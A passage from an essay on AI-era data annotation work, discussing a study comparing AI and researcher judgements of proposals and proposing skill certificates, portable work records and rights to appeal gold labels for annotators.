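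Fable 5 scored higher, 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If all 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. A score that far below chance would suggest a systematic error rather than ignorance. Baig and colleagues find some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal fits the question.

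The result only partly supports human judgement. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' preferences may reflect a shared taste as well as knowledge of what works. People would also probably do worse than 77 per cent on ordinary proposals, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores were confident and far apart.

TASTE also provides little evidence that annotation is secure as an occupation. The people who outperformed the models were safety researchers, who already have another profession. If AI judges take over labels with clear written criteria and specialists keep the hardest ones, the work left for annotators may shrink before they can build a profession around it.

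### Certificates, records and appeals without a profession

Annotators could still gain some of a profession's benefits without restricting who can do the work. One way is a short practical test of labelling skill that several requesters accept. The test could include items with known answers, guidelines the candidate has never seen, and a few cases those guidelines don't cover, to see whether she reports the gap or guesses. The certificate should expire quickly, because models and their mistakes change. A doctor could take the same test and hold the certificate alongside her medical licence.

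Portable records would let annotators keep their reputation when they change platforms. Kumar and Narayanan propose a public system for India in which workers have one identity across platforms and take their ratings and work history with them. The EU directive gives platform workers a similar right to move their ratings and reviews. Approval ratings would be a poor choice for these records, because requesters seldom reject work and nearly everyone on Mechanical Turk ends up above 95 per cent. Accuracy on hidden test items would be more informative to the next requester and could be shared without revealing the items.

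Annotators with such records would need a right to contest gold labels, which are sometimes wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 yes-or-no test items have the wrong gold label. A perfect annotator scores 95, and one who is right 96 per cent of the time scores about 91. If the next requester accepts only people who score 95 or more, it will reject the second annotator because of the previous requester's mistakes. A successful appeal would correct both her record and the gold label, which would otherwise keep distorting other annotators' scores.

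Requesters who worry about getting too many appeals could ask for a written reason and limit appeals from people who nearly always lose. Kumar and Narayanan want a legal right to an explanation and human review of important automated decisions about gig workers, and the EU directive already requires platforms to offer both for decisions such as closing an account. Neither the proposal nor the directive gives annotators a right to dispute what an item means. A requester could grant that right in its own contracts, and would learn from the disputes where its guidelines and gold labels are wrong.
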